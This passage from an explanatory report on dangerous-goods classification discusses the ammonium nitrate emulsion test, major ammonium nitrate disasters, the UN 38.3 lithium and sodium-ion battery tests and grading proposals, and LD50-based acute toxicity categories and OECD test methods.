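In Sweden's example, the water took 23.5 minutes and warmed by 3.5 °C per minute. The emulsion started at 21 °C and had a maximum shipping temperature of 60 °C, so the required time was 2.8 × 23.5 + (60 − 21) / 3.5, or about 77 minutes. An ordinary emulsion that vented violently or burst the vessel before then would fail. The factor of 2.8 was provisional, and Sweden left the final value to the Sub-Committee.

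The 2019 United Nations Manual includes both the original test and the modified one, but without Sweden's time limit. A split at a weld after 20 minutes, which would have counted as a failure under the Swedish proposal, is therefore a "−" in the Manual. The Manual gives five example results for the modified test and none for the original.

According to IHMM (2025), the argument was still going on in July 2025, when the UN's explosives working group acknowledged doubts about whether the test was appropriate and whether laboratories could reproduce its results. Some participants wanted to keep it because there was no other test of how emulsions behave when heated in bulk under confinement. The group asked for more work on whether to remove the test, keep it or change its criteria, with a final report due at the 68th session. It also had not settled how much the tank's material matters.

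### Six disasters

The worst accidents with ammonium nitrate mostly involved solid material, and only one of these six happened aboard a ship. The *Summary and conclusions* of a UN and OECD seminar on the Beirut explosion gives the death tolls for Oppau and Beirut. Wood and Duffield's *Ammonium Nitrate Safety* gives the toll for Toulouse, where eight of the dead were outside the factory. The quantities are estimates, especially for the older accidents.

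| Accident | Quantity | Legal class | Condition of the material | Trigger | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oppau, Germany, 1921 | About 4,500 tonnes in store, of which perhaps a tenth exploded | None in the modern sense; treated as a safe fertilizer | Caked mixture with ammonium sulfate | Blasting to loosen the pile | About 500 |
| Texas City, United States, 1947 | About 2,100 tonnes on the first ship | Shipped as fertilizer, not as an explosive | Wax-coated grains in paper bags | Fire in a closed hold | About 580 |
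| Toulouse, France, 2001 | 300 to 400 tonnes | Rejected stock, outside the normal product grades | Loose pile, probably contaminated | Disputed; probably a reaction with a chlorine compound | 30 |
| West, Texas, 2013 | About 27 tonnes exploded | Oxidizer | Fertilizer in wooden bins | Building fire of disputed origin | 15 |
| Tianjin, China, 2015 | About 800 tonnes | Oxidizer | Stored near other dangerous goods | Fire that started in dried-out nitrocellulose | 173, including 8 missing |
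| Beirut, Lebanon, 2020 | 2,750 tonnes in store | Oxidizer | Bags kept in a port warehouse for six years | Warehouse fire | Over 200 |

At Oppau, workers had used explosives to break up caked fertilizer thousands of times without an accident, and the company wrongly concluded from this that the mixture could not explode. But the company had recently changed its drying process, which probably made some of the fertilizer slightly less dense and less evenly mixed than the fertilizer workers had blasted safely before.

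The fertilizer at Texas City was probably also misclassified, at least by today's rules. Its combustible wax coating would have put it above the 0.2% limit, and so in the explosives class. The fire then heated the cargo in a closed hold. The crew tried to smother the fire with steam, which can put out an ordinary fire by keeping air away but does not work on an oxidizer.

The ammonium nitrate that exploded at Toulouse was a pile of rejects that had picked up other substances, so the transport class of the factory's normal product was a poor guide to the hazard of the pile. The most widely accepted explanation for the explosion is that the wrong chemical ended up on the pile. The European Union later created a separate category for rejected ammonium nitrate in its rules on major industrial hazards.

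At West, the oxidizer class was reasonable for a truckload of fertilizer, but the fertilizer was stored in wooden bins in a wooden building, where a fire could heat and contaminate it. Twelve of the 15 people killed were emergency responders. As at Enschede, people went towards the fire because they did not expect a mass explosion.

The fire at Tianjin began in nitrocellulose, which is safe to ship only while it is wet or otherwise desensitized, and spread to ammonium nitrate that should not have been stored there. The oxidizer class was not the main problem in this case either. Both substances were classified correctly as separate packages, but those classifications gave little protection once the yard where they were stored together caught fire.

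The Beirut explosion is a clear example of a transport class being misused for storage. The ammonium nitrate's oxidizer label was meant to cover a voyage with a crew, a cargo plan and an end date, but the material stayed in a city port for six years despite warnings to officials.

### Why a transport class is a poor guide to storage

Governments often base storage law on transport classes. PreventionWeb's *We must not wait for the next ammonium nitrate blast* reports that storage regulations for ammonium nitrate take the UN transport classification into account. This spares regulators from creating a second system, but the transport tests were not designed to predict how the material behaves in a warehouse fire.

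In the recommended series 2 tests, the largest sample is about half a litre of clean material, normally at room temperature. A warehouse can hold thousands of tonnes for years, and a fire may melt the material, mix it with fuel and trap the gases. A "−" in series 2 shows that the cold sample resisted a particular shock, but not how a large, hot, contaminated pile will behave.

The same difficulty led to the vented pipe test for emulsions in tanks. The oxidizer classification for solid ammonium nitrate includes no similar test, although all six accidents in the table involved solids.

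The hazard class also does not depend on quantity. A 25 kg bag and a 2,750 tonne stockpile of the same product carry the same UN number, so storage rules need their own limits on quantity, distance, building materials and nearby goods.

### Should ammonium nitrate be an explosive?

Major accidents tend to revive the proposal to move all ammonium nitrate into Class 1. Supporters can cite the UN's own test results, in which prills get a "+" in two of the three series 1 tests and porous prills also get a "+" in series 2. Reclassification would require separation distances and licensing wherever storage law is based on the transport class. Firefighters who saw an explosives label would be more likely to withdraw, which might have saved lives in West, Texas.

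Opponents can reply that series 2 exists to exclude from the explosives class substances that explode only under severe conditions. Nitromethane, which also detonates in series 1, is shipped as a flammable liquid. Under a stricter classification, farmers would pay more for fertilizer, and many ports and shipping companies would refuse to handle it. Some exporters might then misdeclare it, as some did with fireworks. A stricter label would also have done little to prevent the Beirut explosion, because the authorities already knew the cargo was dangerous and left it in place.

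Regulators already consider more than behaviour in tests. IHMM reports that the explosives working group recognized in 2025 that some products could meet the definition of Class 1 but belong elsewhere, for reasons such as the amount of explosive and the benefit to society. The group was discussing the definition in general, not ammonium nitrate, but the argument about benefit applies better to fertilizer than to most products.

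Stricter storage rules are easier to justify than a new transport class, because most of these accidents happened in storage. A government can limit the size of stockpiles or ban wooden bins without requiring every farm delivery to be shipped as an explosive. The case against a new transport class is weaker for porous grades made for blasting, because they come closer to meeting the explosives criteria and treating them like fertilizer does not help food production.

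### Rule changes since Beirut

The UN has not moved ordinary ammonium nitrate into Class 1 since 2020. At first, it responded mainly by exchanging experience. *Announcing the summary and conclusions from the UN OECD seminar*, published by the cargo handling association ICHCA, reports that more than 500 people from 48 countries took part. South Africa set up a task group on ammonium nitrate and, according to IHMM, shared its lessons with the UN Sub-Committee.

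Some governments changed their own storage rules. India's Ammonium Nitrate (Amendment) Rules 2021 require importers to move the chemical from the port to storage elsewhere. They also let the authorities auction seized stock, so that abandoned cargo does not have to stay in a warehouse during a long court case.

The changes to the UN tests have been more technical. In December 2024 the committee amended the UN Manual's sections on test series 1, 2 and 8, and added an appendix on the specifications and procedures for Koenen tubes. These amendments may make results more consistent between laboratories, but they don't cover a large stockpile in a burning warehouse.

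## Testing lithium and sodium-ion batteries for transport

Unlike ammonium nitrate, a lithium battery can start a fire by itself. It stores energy and usually holds a flammable liquid in the same sealed case. If damage, a manufacturing defect or an outside fire makes a cell hot enough, it goes into thermal runaway, in which its own reactions produce heat faster than the heat can escape. The cell may then release gas, burn or burst, and heat the cells next to it.

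None of the older hazard classes suited lithium batteries, so the UN put them in Class 9 with other miscellaneous dangerous goods. At first, UN 3090 and UN 3091 covered every kind of lithium battery. The UN later gave lithium-ion batteries their own numbers, and sodium-ion batteries now have their own too.

| Type | Batteries on their own | Packed with or installed in equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Lithium metal | UN 3090 | UN 3091 |
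| Lithium ion | UN 3480 | UN 3481 |
| Sodium ion | UN 3551 | UN 3552 |

Lithium metal batteries contain metallic lithium, and most can't be recharged. Lithium-ion batteries, the kind in phones and electric cars, are rechargeable and contain no metallic lithium.

Section 38.3 of the United Nations Manual sets out eight tests for lithium and sodium-ion batteries, T.1 to T.8, which have changed over the years. A working group on the tests first met in November 2008, and its proposed revisions appear in the United Nations document *Testing of lithium batteries and cells* (2010), submitted by France and PRBA, a battery trade association.

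A battery type does not need retesting each time the Manual changes, so two batteries that have both "passed 38.3" may have passed different tests. Under ICAO's *Draft Amendments to Part 2 of the Technical Instructions* (2025), a type remains valid if it passed the version in force when it was tested, going back to the first amendment to the Manual's third edition. Types that met only the unamended third edition are no longer valid, although batteries of those types made before 1 July 2003 can still be transported.

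### The eight tests

The Manual distinguishes between a cell, which has one positive and one negative electrode, and a battery, which is normally two or more connected cells with a case, terminals and protective devices. Cells go through every test except T.7. Batteries go through T.1 to T.5, and rechargeable ones also go through T.7. The details below come from the 2019 edition.

| Test | What the laboratory does | What counts as failure |
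|---|---|---|
| T.1, altitude | Stores the sample for at least 6 hours at about a ninth of normal air pressure | Leakage, venting, rupture, disassembly, fire, or a voltage drop of more than 10% |
| T.2, temperature | Moves it between 72 °C and −40 °C for ten cycles, with at least 6 hours at each extreme | As T.1 |
| T.3, vibration | Shakes it for 3 hours in each of three positions, at 7 to 200 cycles per second | As T.1 |
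| T.4, shock | Gives it 18 sharp jolts, three in each direction along three axes | As T.1 |
| T.5, external short circuit | Heats it to 57 °C and connects its terminals through less than 0.1 ohm | A case temperature above 170 °C, rupture, disassembly or fire, up to 6 hours later |
| T.6, impact or crush | Drops a 9.1 kg weight from 61 cm onto a steel bar lying across the cell, or squeezes the cell between flat surfaces | A case temperature above 170 °C, disassembly or fire, up to 6 hours later |
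| T.7, overcharge | Charges a battery for 24 hours at twice the manufacturer's maximum current | Disassembly or fire, up to 7 days later |
| T.8, forced discharge | Uses a 12 volt supply to drive current through a cell that is already empty | Disassembly or fire, up to 7 days later |

In a rupture, the case breaks open and exposes or spills its contents. In a disassembly, solid parts fly out, but a cell can eject some parts and still pass if they don't penetrate an aluminium wire screen 25 cm away. Leakage includes any visible escape of electrolyte, the material that carries charge between the electrodes, and any loss of weight above a small limit, which is 0.1 g for a 50 g cell.

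Venting is a release of gas designed to stop the case from bursting. It counts as a failure in tests T.1 to T.4 but not in the other four, so a cell can release flammable gas when crushed and still pass.

T.6 has an impact version for cylindrical cells at least 18 mm in diameter and a crush version for all other cells. In the crush version, the technician stops when the force reaches 13 kilonewtons, the voltage drops by 100 millivolts or the cell loses half its thickness, whichever comes first. A falling voltage can be the first sign of an internal short circuit, so the technician may release the pressure just as the cell begins to fail. The laboratory then watches the cell for another 6 hours.

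Heavy batteries get gentler treatment in T.3 and T.4. The vibration peaks at 8 times the acceleration of gravity for cells and small batteries, but at only 2 times for batteries over 12 kg. For the shock test, the minimum peak acceleration for a battery over 12 kg is the smaller of 50 times gravity and this value:

Acceleration = √(30,000 / mass in kg)

A 300 kg battery therefore needs to survive jolts of only 10 times gravity.

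The UN is still adjusting the tests. According to the United Nations, the December 2024 amendments added a detailed definition of battery rupture and rules for measuring the temperature of the case. Both matter for a borderline result, because a sensor on a cooler part of the case could miss a temperature above 170 °C. In July 2026 a working group was preparing changes to T.2, T.3 and T.5, according to Myndigheten för civilt försvar's *Rapport från det 68:e mötet med FN:s subkommitté TDG* (2026), a Swedish government report on that summer's UN session. Some delegates objected to borrowing a NATO vibration standard for T.3, because military conditions differ from those in civilian transport.

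### What forty cells can show

The laboratory runs T.1 to T.5 in sequence on the same samples, so a cell weakened by vibration still has to survive the short circuit. It needs fresh cells for T.6 and T.8. For rechargeable products, half the samples are new and the other half have been charged and discharged 25 times.

| Test | Rechargeable cells | Rechargeable batteries up to 12 kg | Rechargeable batteries over 12 kg |
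|---|---|---|---|
| T.1 to T.5 | 10, fully charged | 8, fully charged | 4, fully charged |
| T.6 | 10, half charged | Not required | Not required |
| T.7 | Not required | 8 | 4 |
| T.8 | 20, empty | Not required | Not required |

The laboratory can reuse batteries from T.1 to T.5 in T.7 if they are undamaged. Non-rechargeable cells also need 40 samples, 20 of them for T.1 to T.5.

Testing 40 cells is enough to reveal a bad design but not a rare manufacturing defect. If one cell in a thousand has a defect, a random sample of 40 has about a 4% chance of including at least one defective cell. A factory can then ship millions of cells based on that one set of tests.

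The transport rules also regulate how the batteries are made. The ICAO text requires a quality management programme with inspection records, staff training and process controls to prevent internal short circuits. Manufacturers can run this programme themselves, without outside certification, but must give the authorities a copy on request.

When a manufacturer builds a lithium-ion battery from smaller batteries that have already passed, the testing required for the complete battery depends on how much energy it stores. Up to 6,200 watt-hours, the laboratory tests one complete unit for vibration, shock, short circuit and overcharge. Above that, it doesn't need to test the complete battery if someone has verified that the design prevents overcharging, short circuits and excessive discharge between its parts. This saves the cost of destroying very large batteries, but relies more on engineering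 judgement.

It can be unclear what counts as one battery. In 2025 China asked the UN about packs containing several batteries that can power different devices, and about assemblies with connections that are removed before transport. IHMM reports that Germany suggested sending the question to a working group. The answer affects the tests and the small-battery exemptions, because both depend on size.

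### When a new design needs new tests

A change to a tested design creates a new type, which needs its own tests, in any of these cases:

- In a non-rechargeable cell or battery, the mass of the cathode, anode or electrolyte changes by more than 0.1 g or 20%, whichever is greater.
- In a rechargeable one, the stored energy changes by more than 20% or the voltage rises by more than 20%.
- The change would cause the product to fail any of the tests.

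The third case is circular, since a manufacturer can't be sure that a change would cause a failure without running the test. To help manufacturers decide, the Manual lists changes that might qualify, such as a new electrode material, a different vent, a different number of cells or new protective software. A software update that lets a battery charge faster could therefore require a new test, even with the same hardware.

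Repairs raise the same problem, because under a note in the ICAO text, a repaired, refurbished or remanufactured battery "may" count as a different type. The company that did the repair therefore decides whether it does, though an inspector can disagree. The 2026 session adopted a British proposal to simplify the Manual's paragraph on design changes and remove unclear text.

If a battery type fails, the manufacturer must correct the cause before testing it again. This prevents manufacturers from repeating the tests on the same weak design until one set of samples happens to pass.

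### The test summary

Manufacturers and distributors of batteries made after 30 June 2003 must make a test summary available to others in the supply chain, except for button cells installed in equipment. The summary must be signed and must identify the manufacturer, the laboratory and the battery. It also gives the test report's number and date, the result of each test and the edition of the Manual that the laboratory used.

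A shipper can use the report number to check the summary with the laboratory. But the summary describes a type of battery, and it can't show whether the battery in the box matches that type. A seller could attach a genuine summary to a cheaper copy with the same model number, and a clerk checking the paperwork would see nothing wrong.

New battery designs also have to be shipped to a laboratory for testing before they can have a test summary. ICAO's *Amendments to Part 3 of the Technical Instructions* (2025) would let cargo aircraft carry untested prototypes and production runs of up to 100 a year. The authorities in the country of origin and the airline's country must both approve the shipment, and special packing rules apply.

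### A condition of carriage

The section 38.3 tests give only a pass or a fail, whereas the bonfire test helps to decide an explosive's division. A battery generally has to pass before it can travel under its UN number. That number depends on the battery's chemistry and on whether it travels with equipment.

Passing tests T.1 to T.8 provides little information about how a battery would burn if it failed, because the samples that pass are the ones that did not catch fire. Two designs can have the same test results and UN number even though in one a single cell might fail and cool down, while the other might burn from end to end and ignite the next box.

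### Sodium-ion and hybrid batteries

The UN has extended the same approach to sodium-ion batteries, which work much like lithium-ion ones but use sodium to carry the charge. The transport entries for them cover rechargeable designs with an organic electrolyte and no metallic sodium. These entries take effect on a separate timetable for each mode of transport.

The ICAO text's conditions for sodium-ion batteries closely follow those for lithium. The battery type must pass the applicable 38.3 tests. The battery needs a vent or a design that prevents a violent rupture, protection against short circuits and, where cells are connected in parallel, protection against dangerous reverse currents. The manufacturer needs the same quality programme as for lithium and must provide a test summary.

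In December 2024 the UN also adopted rules for hybrid batteries, which combine lithium-ion and sodium-ion cells in one electrical circuit. The laboratory tests the whole battery as a lithium-ion battery, and each type of cell inside it must also pass its own tests. The battery is then transported under a lithium-ion entry, however few lithium-ion cells it contains. A car powered only by such a battery is transported as a lithium-ion vehicle.

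This rule is easy to apply because nobody has to work out which chemistry dominates. But it assigns hybrids to an entry by their contents, without any test of whether they burn more like lithium-ion or sodium-ion batteries.

### Fires in cargo aircraft

Two accidents showed how serious a cargo fire involving batteries could be. On 3 September 2010, a UPS Boeing 747 crashed in Dubai, killing both pilots, after a fire that investigators traced to an area of the cargo containing lithium batteries. On 28 July 2011, an Asiana Airlines 747 crashed into the sea off South Korea after a cargo fire, killing both pilots. The second accident is weaker evidence because the aircraft carried flammable liquids as well as lithium-ion batteries, and investigators could not determine what started the fire.

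Fire tests by the US Federal Aviation Administration showed that thermal runaway could spread from one cell through a whole box. Halon, the gas used to fight fires in many aircraft holds, put out open flames but did not stop the heat from spreading between cells.

Air regulators responded with limits that apply even to batteries that have passed the 38.3 tests. Lithium-ion batteries shipped on their own, under UN 3480, can't travel as cargo on passenger aircraft. They can travel on cargo aircraft only if they are charged to no more than 30% of their capacity. ICAO's *Progress report of the informal working group on the hazard-based classification system* (2024) links both restrictions to work on a new way of classifying batteries.

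The charge limit makes sense because a partly charged cell has less energy to release. However, the same limit applies to a battery that would burn violently and one that would barely react. It is also hard to enforce, since an inspector can't see the charge level from outside the box.

Special provision 188 exempts small batteries from most of the transport rules, but many exempt batteries can end up in the same container at sea. IMO's *Batteries* (2026), a paper from several governments and shipping organizations to the UN's shipping agency, calls this a "significant safety gap" and points to a lack of hazard communication. Together, the batteries can hold enough energy for a serious fire, even if each is small enough to justify its exemption.

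### Grading batteries by how they fail

The UN began work on a more detailed system in 2016 at ICAO's request, according to ICAO's *Update on Progress Made by the UN Sub-Committee's Informal Working Group* (2024). The working group planned to set criteria for sorting batteries by hazard, then decide the transport conditions for each category. ICAO hosted the working group's first meeting in March 2017.

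Under the proposal, batteries would still have to pass 38.3. In the additional tests, the laboratory would deliberately cause thermal runaway and measure what happens next:

- **Propagation.** Does the reaction spread from the first cell to its neighbours?
- **Heat.** How much heat do the cells release?
- **Gas.** How much gas comes out, and can it burn?

The laboratory would also examine how the level of charge affects the results. The *Executive Summary of the 68th Session of the UN Sub-Committee of Experts* (2026), by the packaging company Americase, describes propagation as the most important of these factors because it determines whether a fault stays in one cell or spreads to the whole load.

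Early results suggest that the tests can distinguish between designs that 38.3 does not. ICAO reports that Japan tried a draft version on lithium-ion cells with solid electrolytes. None of them went into thermal runaway, and the heated cell never became hotter than the plate heating it. The results suggested that these cells were less dangerous to transport than conventional ones. Some batteries may therefore deserve lighter rules, but not every battery sold as "solid-state" will necessarily behave the same way. South Korea has asked the UN to define the term, either by the materials or by how the battery performs.

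The trade publication HCB Magazine (2022) wrote that a successful system could end the constant revision of the battery rules. But progress has been slow. In a presentation on the project, Kerchner (2022) gave 1 January 2027 as the earliest date the system could take effect, and laboratories still had to check whether the tests were feasible and repeatable. Repeatability matters more for a grading system than for a pass or fail test, because each extra category adds a boundary where two laboratories can disagree.

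### The 2026 proposal and its critics

The working group submitted its first complete draft to the UN session of June and July 2026. According to Myndigheten för civilt försvar, the draft has four hazard types, A to D, plus an exempt group, with four new UN numbers. A battery's type would determine its packing rules. Most delegates supported the idea but disagreed about the details.

One dispute concerned the number of UN entries. With only four, regulators would have to put many conditions in special provisions, which could make the rules too complicated. Americase reports that the working group has since agreed on 10 to 12 UN numbers, although some delegates want more. Delegates also wanted an easy way to check a battery's charge if the rules would depend on it.

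The Medical Device Transport Council (MDTC) supported lighter rules for safer batteries but objected to the cost of testing. It estimated that the tests would cost $25,000 to $35,000 per battery design, or $5 million to $7 million for a company with 200 designs, and noted that many companies have hundreds. MDTC also warned that more batteries might count as dangerous goods, and that some medical devices might need new approval if their packaging changed. It asked the UN to deal with the safest batteries first and collect more information on costs and benefits.

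Supporters point out that manufacturers of batteries that do not spread fire could be exempt from many of the current rules, which gives them a reason to pay for the tests and design safer products. The old and new systems would also run side by side for some years, with a suggested end date of 2032 at the earliest. This transition would spread the cost of testing over time but not reduce it, and a company that makes a few thousand specialized devices a year has fewer sales from which to recover that cost than a phone manufacturer.

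At the same session, China proposed raising the energy limit for exempt lithium-ion cells from 20 to 40 watt-hours. It argued that the 2006 limit was out of date, and that cells between 2 and 50 watt-hours behaved similarly in tests. Other delegates replied that safety, not the market, should determine the limit, and most wanted more data. China withdrew the proposal. Americase reports that the session still adopted a 50 watt-hour limit for single-cell batteries, which are cells fitted with parts such as terminals or protective devices. If China's data are right, stored energy is a poor guide to hazard in this range, which makes the present limits hard to defend and strengthens the case for measuring how batteries fail.

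The Sub-Committee will consider a revised grading proposal at its session from 23 November to 1 December 2026. This is the last session before the next edition of the Model Regulations, so without an agreement the system would be delayed by another two-year cycle.

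## Measuring acute toxicity and assigning a category

Unlike batteries, which pass or fail their tests, poisons are classified by their strength. Acute toxicity is the harm from a single dose or from several doses within 24 hours. It is usually measured by the LD50, the dose in milligrams per kilogram of body weight that would kill half of a large group of test animals. A lower LD50 means a stronger poison. For gases, vapours and dusts, the equivalent is the LC50, the concentration in air that would kill half the animals.

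### Where the LD50 came from

In the 1920s, researchers usually reported a poison's "minimal lethal dose". Trevan (1927), in *The Error of Determination of Toxicity*, argued that this term had no fixed meaning, because the amount of poison needed to kill an animal varies within a species. One author might report the dose that killed an occasional animal, and another the dose that killed them all. The second dose was nearly four times the first for cocaine in mice, and about 20 times the first for dysentery toxin.

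Trevan wanted to check the strength of medicines that were not available in pure form, such as insulin and digitalis, rather than to classify chemicals.

In one experiment, he injected more than 300 mice with different doses of cocaine, counted the deaths and drew a smooth curve through the results.

| Dose for a 20 g mouse | Share of mice killed, from the curve |
|---|---|
| 0.3 mg | 1% |
| 0.4 mg | 16% |
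| 0.5 mg | 54% |
| 0.6 mg | 79% |
| 0.7 mg | 90% |
| 0.8 mg | 96.5% |

The dose that kills 50% is between 0.4 and 0.5 mg, and simple interpolation gives a more exact figure:

LD50 = 0.4 + 0.1 × (50 − 16) / (54 − 16) = 0.49 mg

For a 20 g mouse, that is about 24 mg/kg.

Trevan chose the 50% point because it represents the average animal and because a laboratory can find it without mapping the whole dose-response curve. Death is also a convenient endpoint because, as *What does LD50 mean?* explains, it allows comparisons between chemicals that poison the body in very different ways.

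Trevan showed how unreliable small tests are. If a laboratory gives 30 mice the exact LD50, anywhere from 7 to 23 of them may die by chance. With only five mice per dose, the laboratory could confuse 0.38 mg of cocaine with 0.7 mg. The animals' sensitivity could change too. In one series of insulin tests, the dose that gave half the mice convulsions was 54% higher than usual, and Trevan never found out why.

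### The cut-offs

The GHS sorts substances into five categories by their LD50 or LC50. The limits below come from the tenth edition, which the United Nations published in 2023 and has since replaced with the eleventh. A result exactly on a limit goes in the more severe category.

| GHS category | Swallowed (mg/kg) | On the skin (mg/kg) | Gas (parts per million) | Vapour (mg per litre) | Dust or mist (mg per litre) |
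|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 5 | Up to 50 | Up to 100 | Up to 0.5 | Up to 0.05 |
| 2 | 5 to 50 | 50 to 200 | 100 to 500 | 0.5 to 2 | 0.05 to 0.5 |
| 3 | 50 to 300 | 200 to 1,000 | 500 to 2,500 | 2 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 4 | 300 to 2,000 | 1,000 to 2,000 | 2,500 to 20,000 | 10 to 20 | 1 to 5 |
| 5 | 2,000 to 5,000 | 2,000 to 5,000 | No fixed figure | No fixed figure | No fixed figure |

If people reacted exactly as rats do, 5 mg/kg would be 0.35 g for a 70 kg adult, and 300 mg/kg would be 21 g.

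Category 5 is for substances of low toxicity that might still harm vulnerable people. The GHS discourages animal tests in this category's dose range. Some jurisdictions, including the EU, leave the category out, and the EU table in REACHonline stops at Category 4.

The transport packing groups use some of the same limits. These are the figures in the US rule, as copied by FindLaw.

| Packing group | Swallowed (mg/kg) | On the skin (mg/kg) | Dust or mist (mg per litre) |
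|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 5 | Up to 50 | Up to 0.2 |
| II | 5 to 50 | 50 to 200 | 0.2 to 2 |
| III | 50 to 300 | 200 to 1,000 | 2 to 4 |

Packing groups I to III match GHS Categories 1 to 3 for swallowing, skin contact and inhalation of dusts. The transport limits for dusts are four times as high because they are for one hour of exposure, while the GHS limits are for four hours. The GHS converts one-hour results for dusts by dividing them by four, which turns the transport limits of 0.2, 2 and 4 into the GHS limits of 0.05, 0.5 and 1.

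For vapours, classification under the transport rules also depends on the highest concentration the vapour can reach in air. A poisonous liquid that barely evaporates is less likely to harm someone who walks past a leaking drum.

The limits are conventions, and regulators have changed them. An older version of the US transport rule set the upper LD50 limit for swallowed substances at 200 mg/kg for solids and 500 mg/kg for liquids. A liquid with an oral LD50 of 400 mg/kg is no longer classified as toxic for transport.

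### How often repeated tests agree

Between 1964 and 1979, several research groups compared results within and between laboratories. Each study covered fewer than 30 chemicals, and together they showed that the rats' strain and age, and the liquid used to deliver the dose, could affect the result.

Karmaus, Mansouri and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of Variability Across Rat Acute Oral Systemic Toxicity Studies*, used a much larger collection of 7,574 results for 2,441 chemicals. They removed errors by hand, including a range of 500 to 2,000 mg/kg that a database had recorded as 5,002,000. On average, studies of the same chemical agreed on its category about 60% of the time.

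| Category in one study | Same category | Milder category | More severe category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 47% | Not possible |
| 2 | 49% | 43% | 8% |
| 3 | 62% | 31% | 7% |
| 4 | 66% | 22% | 12% |
| 5 | 75% | Not possible | 25% |

Test results were least consistent for chemicals in Categories 1 and 2. When one result placed a chemical in either category and another result differed, the other usually indicated lower toxicity, partly because most of the chemicals in the collection had low toxicity.

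The 60% figure is approximate because the calculation has two opposing biases. The formula counts every study of a chemical that was ever in a given category, including the study that put it there. A chemical with two conflicting results therefore still scores 50%, which overstates agreement. The team also kept only one copy of identical results because it couldn't tell a repeated study from a duplicated record, and this probably removed some real agreement.

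The team found no explanation in the chemicals' structure, physical properties or uses. It concluded that the variation probably came from the animals or from how laboratories ran the tests, but the records lacked the details needed to check this. Both the strain of animal and its handling can matter. The lethal dose of the dioxin TCDD is at least 400 times higher in one strain of rat than in another, and picking rats up by the tail can make them more prone to convulsions.

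### A result near the 300 line

Karmaus and colleagues also estimated a margin of uncertainty for the LD50 itself. For each of 1,885 chemicals, they measured how far results typically fell from that chemical's median on a logarithmic scale. They multiplied the typical distance by 2.5 to get a margin of ±0.24 log10 units, which is equivalent to dividing or multiplying the LD50 by about 1.74.

Suppose a laboratory measures an LD50 of 400 mg/kg. The margin runs from 400 / 1.74 to 400 × 1.74, or about 230 to 695 mg/kg, which includes the 300 mg/kg limit. A substance with an LD50 of 400 mg/kg is in GHS Category 4 and outside Division 6.1, so it can travel without a toxic label if it has no other hazard. If its LD50 were 230 mg/kg, it would be in Category 3 and packing group III.

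The same calculation shows how little of each category is safely away from a boundary.

| GHS category | Full range (mg/kg) | Results whose whole margin stays in the category (mg/kg) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 to 50 | About 9 to 29 |
| 3 | 50 to 300 | About 87 to 173 |
| 4 | 300 to 2,000 | About 521 to 1,151 |

For some chemicals, even this margin is far too narrow. Two studies of thiourea gave values of 20 and 1,860 mg/kg. Two studies of iridium tetrachloride gave 4.67 and 1,560 mg/kg, which fall in Categories 1 and 4 respectively.

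The classification rules use the LD50 as a single number and make no allowance for its margin of error. A company that gets a result of 400 mg/kg has no reason to pay for a second study that might give 250 mg/kg and a stricter classification.

### Three replacements for the classical test

In the classical test, laboratories gave different doses to several groups of animals and estimated the LD50 from the deaths. The OECD, which publishes test methods that many governments accept, called this Test Guideline (TG) 401. It deleted the guideline in 2002, and three other methods replaced it.

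In the fixed dose procedure (TG 420), the laboratory tries to avoid killing animals. It first doses single rats to choose a level, then gives that dose to a group of five. According to the OECD, the main study uses only moderately toxic doses. The technician looks for "evident toxicity", signs clear enough to predict severe effects at the next dose up. Draft guidance from NC3Rs (2022), a British centre that works to reduce animal testing, lists signs such as lethargy, slow breathing and a hunched posture. Relying on these signs instead of deaths spares the animals some suffering, but technicians are more likely to disagree about them.

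In the acute toxic class method (TG 423), the laboratory doses three rats at a time and uses the number of deaths to choose the next step.

In the up-and-down procedure (TG 425), the laboratory usually doses one rat at a time. If the rat survives, the next dose is about 3.2 times higher, and if it dies, the next dose is lower by the same factor. Without earlier information, the OECD suggests starting near 175 mg/kg. The doses cluster around the LD50, so the laboratory can estimate it with a confidence interval. OECD's *Test No. 425* warns that the estimate is biased towards the starting dose, so the first dose should be below the expected LD50. It also warns of large errors for chemicals with a shallow dose-response curve, where deaths are spread over a wide range of doses.

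| Method | Animals | What the laboratory counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical test (TG 401) | At least 20 in its last version | Deaths | LD50 |
| Fixed dose (TG 420) | 5 at each main dose, plus a few to choose the dose | Mainly signs of toxicity | Category |
| Acute toxic class (TG 423) | Usually 6 to 12 | Deaths | Category |
| Up-and-down (TG 425) | Up to 15 in the main test | Deaths | LD50 and category |

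In all three replacement tests, an animal counts as a death if the laboratory has to put it down because it is dying or in severe distress. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accepts any of the three in place of the traditional test, according to its rule in J. J. Keller's *TSCA acute oral toxicity*.

### One substance through TG 423

OECD's *Acute Oral Toxicity* (2001) sets the possible doses for TG 423 at 5, 50, 300 and 2,000 mg/kg. These are also the upper limits of GHS Categories 1 to 4. The OECD revised the method in 2001 partly because countries had agreed on those limits, and it designed the test to match them.

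A laboratory is testing a new solvent whose true LD50, unknown to the laboratory, is about 400 mg/kg. When there is no information about a substance, the recommended starting dose is 300 mg/kg. The laboratory normally uses young adult female rats, because females are slightly more sensitive where the sexes differ. The rats go without food overnight and receive the solvent through a stomach tube.

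| Step | Dose | Deaths | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 mg/kg, 3 rats | 1 | Repeat the dose |
| 2 | 300 mg/kg, 3 new rats | 1 | Go up to 2,000 mg/kg |
| 3 | 2,000 mg/kg, 3 new rats | 3 | Stop and assign Category 4 |

Before each new step, the laboratory waits until it is confident that the surviving rats will live. It normally observes every rat for 14 days.

The solvent is in Category 4 after a test on nine rats, although nobody has calculated its LD50. The laboratory couldn't calculate it from these results because TG 423 requires at least two doses that killed some but not all of the rats, and only the 300 mg/kg dose did. Classification doesn't require a precise LD50, and the OECD states that the method is not intended to produce one.

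Chance still plays a large part near a limit. If two or three rats in either group had died at 300 mg/kg, the laboratory would have tested 50 mg/kg next, and the solvent would probably have ended up in Category 3. Suppose each rat has a one in three chance of dying at 300 mg/kg. The chance of at most one death in a group of three is 20/27, so the chance of at most one death in each of the two groups is (20/27)², or about 55%. The solvent therefore has about a 45% chance of being tested at the lower dose.

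Under this rule, testing of a substance with an LD50 of exactly 300 mg/kg would move up to the higher dose only a quarter of the time, so a borderline product is more likely to get a label that is too strict than one that is too mild. However, the manufacturer may get a different answer if it repeats the test.

### Computer models and cell tests

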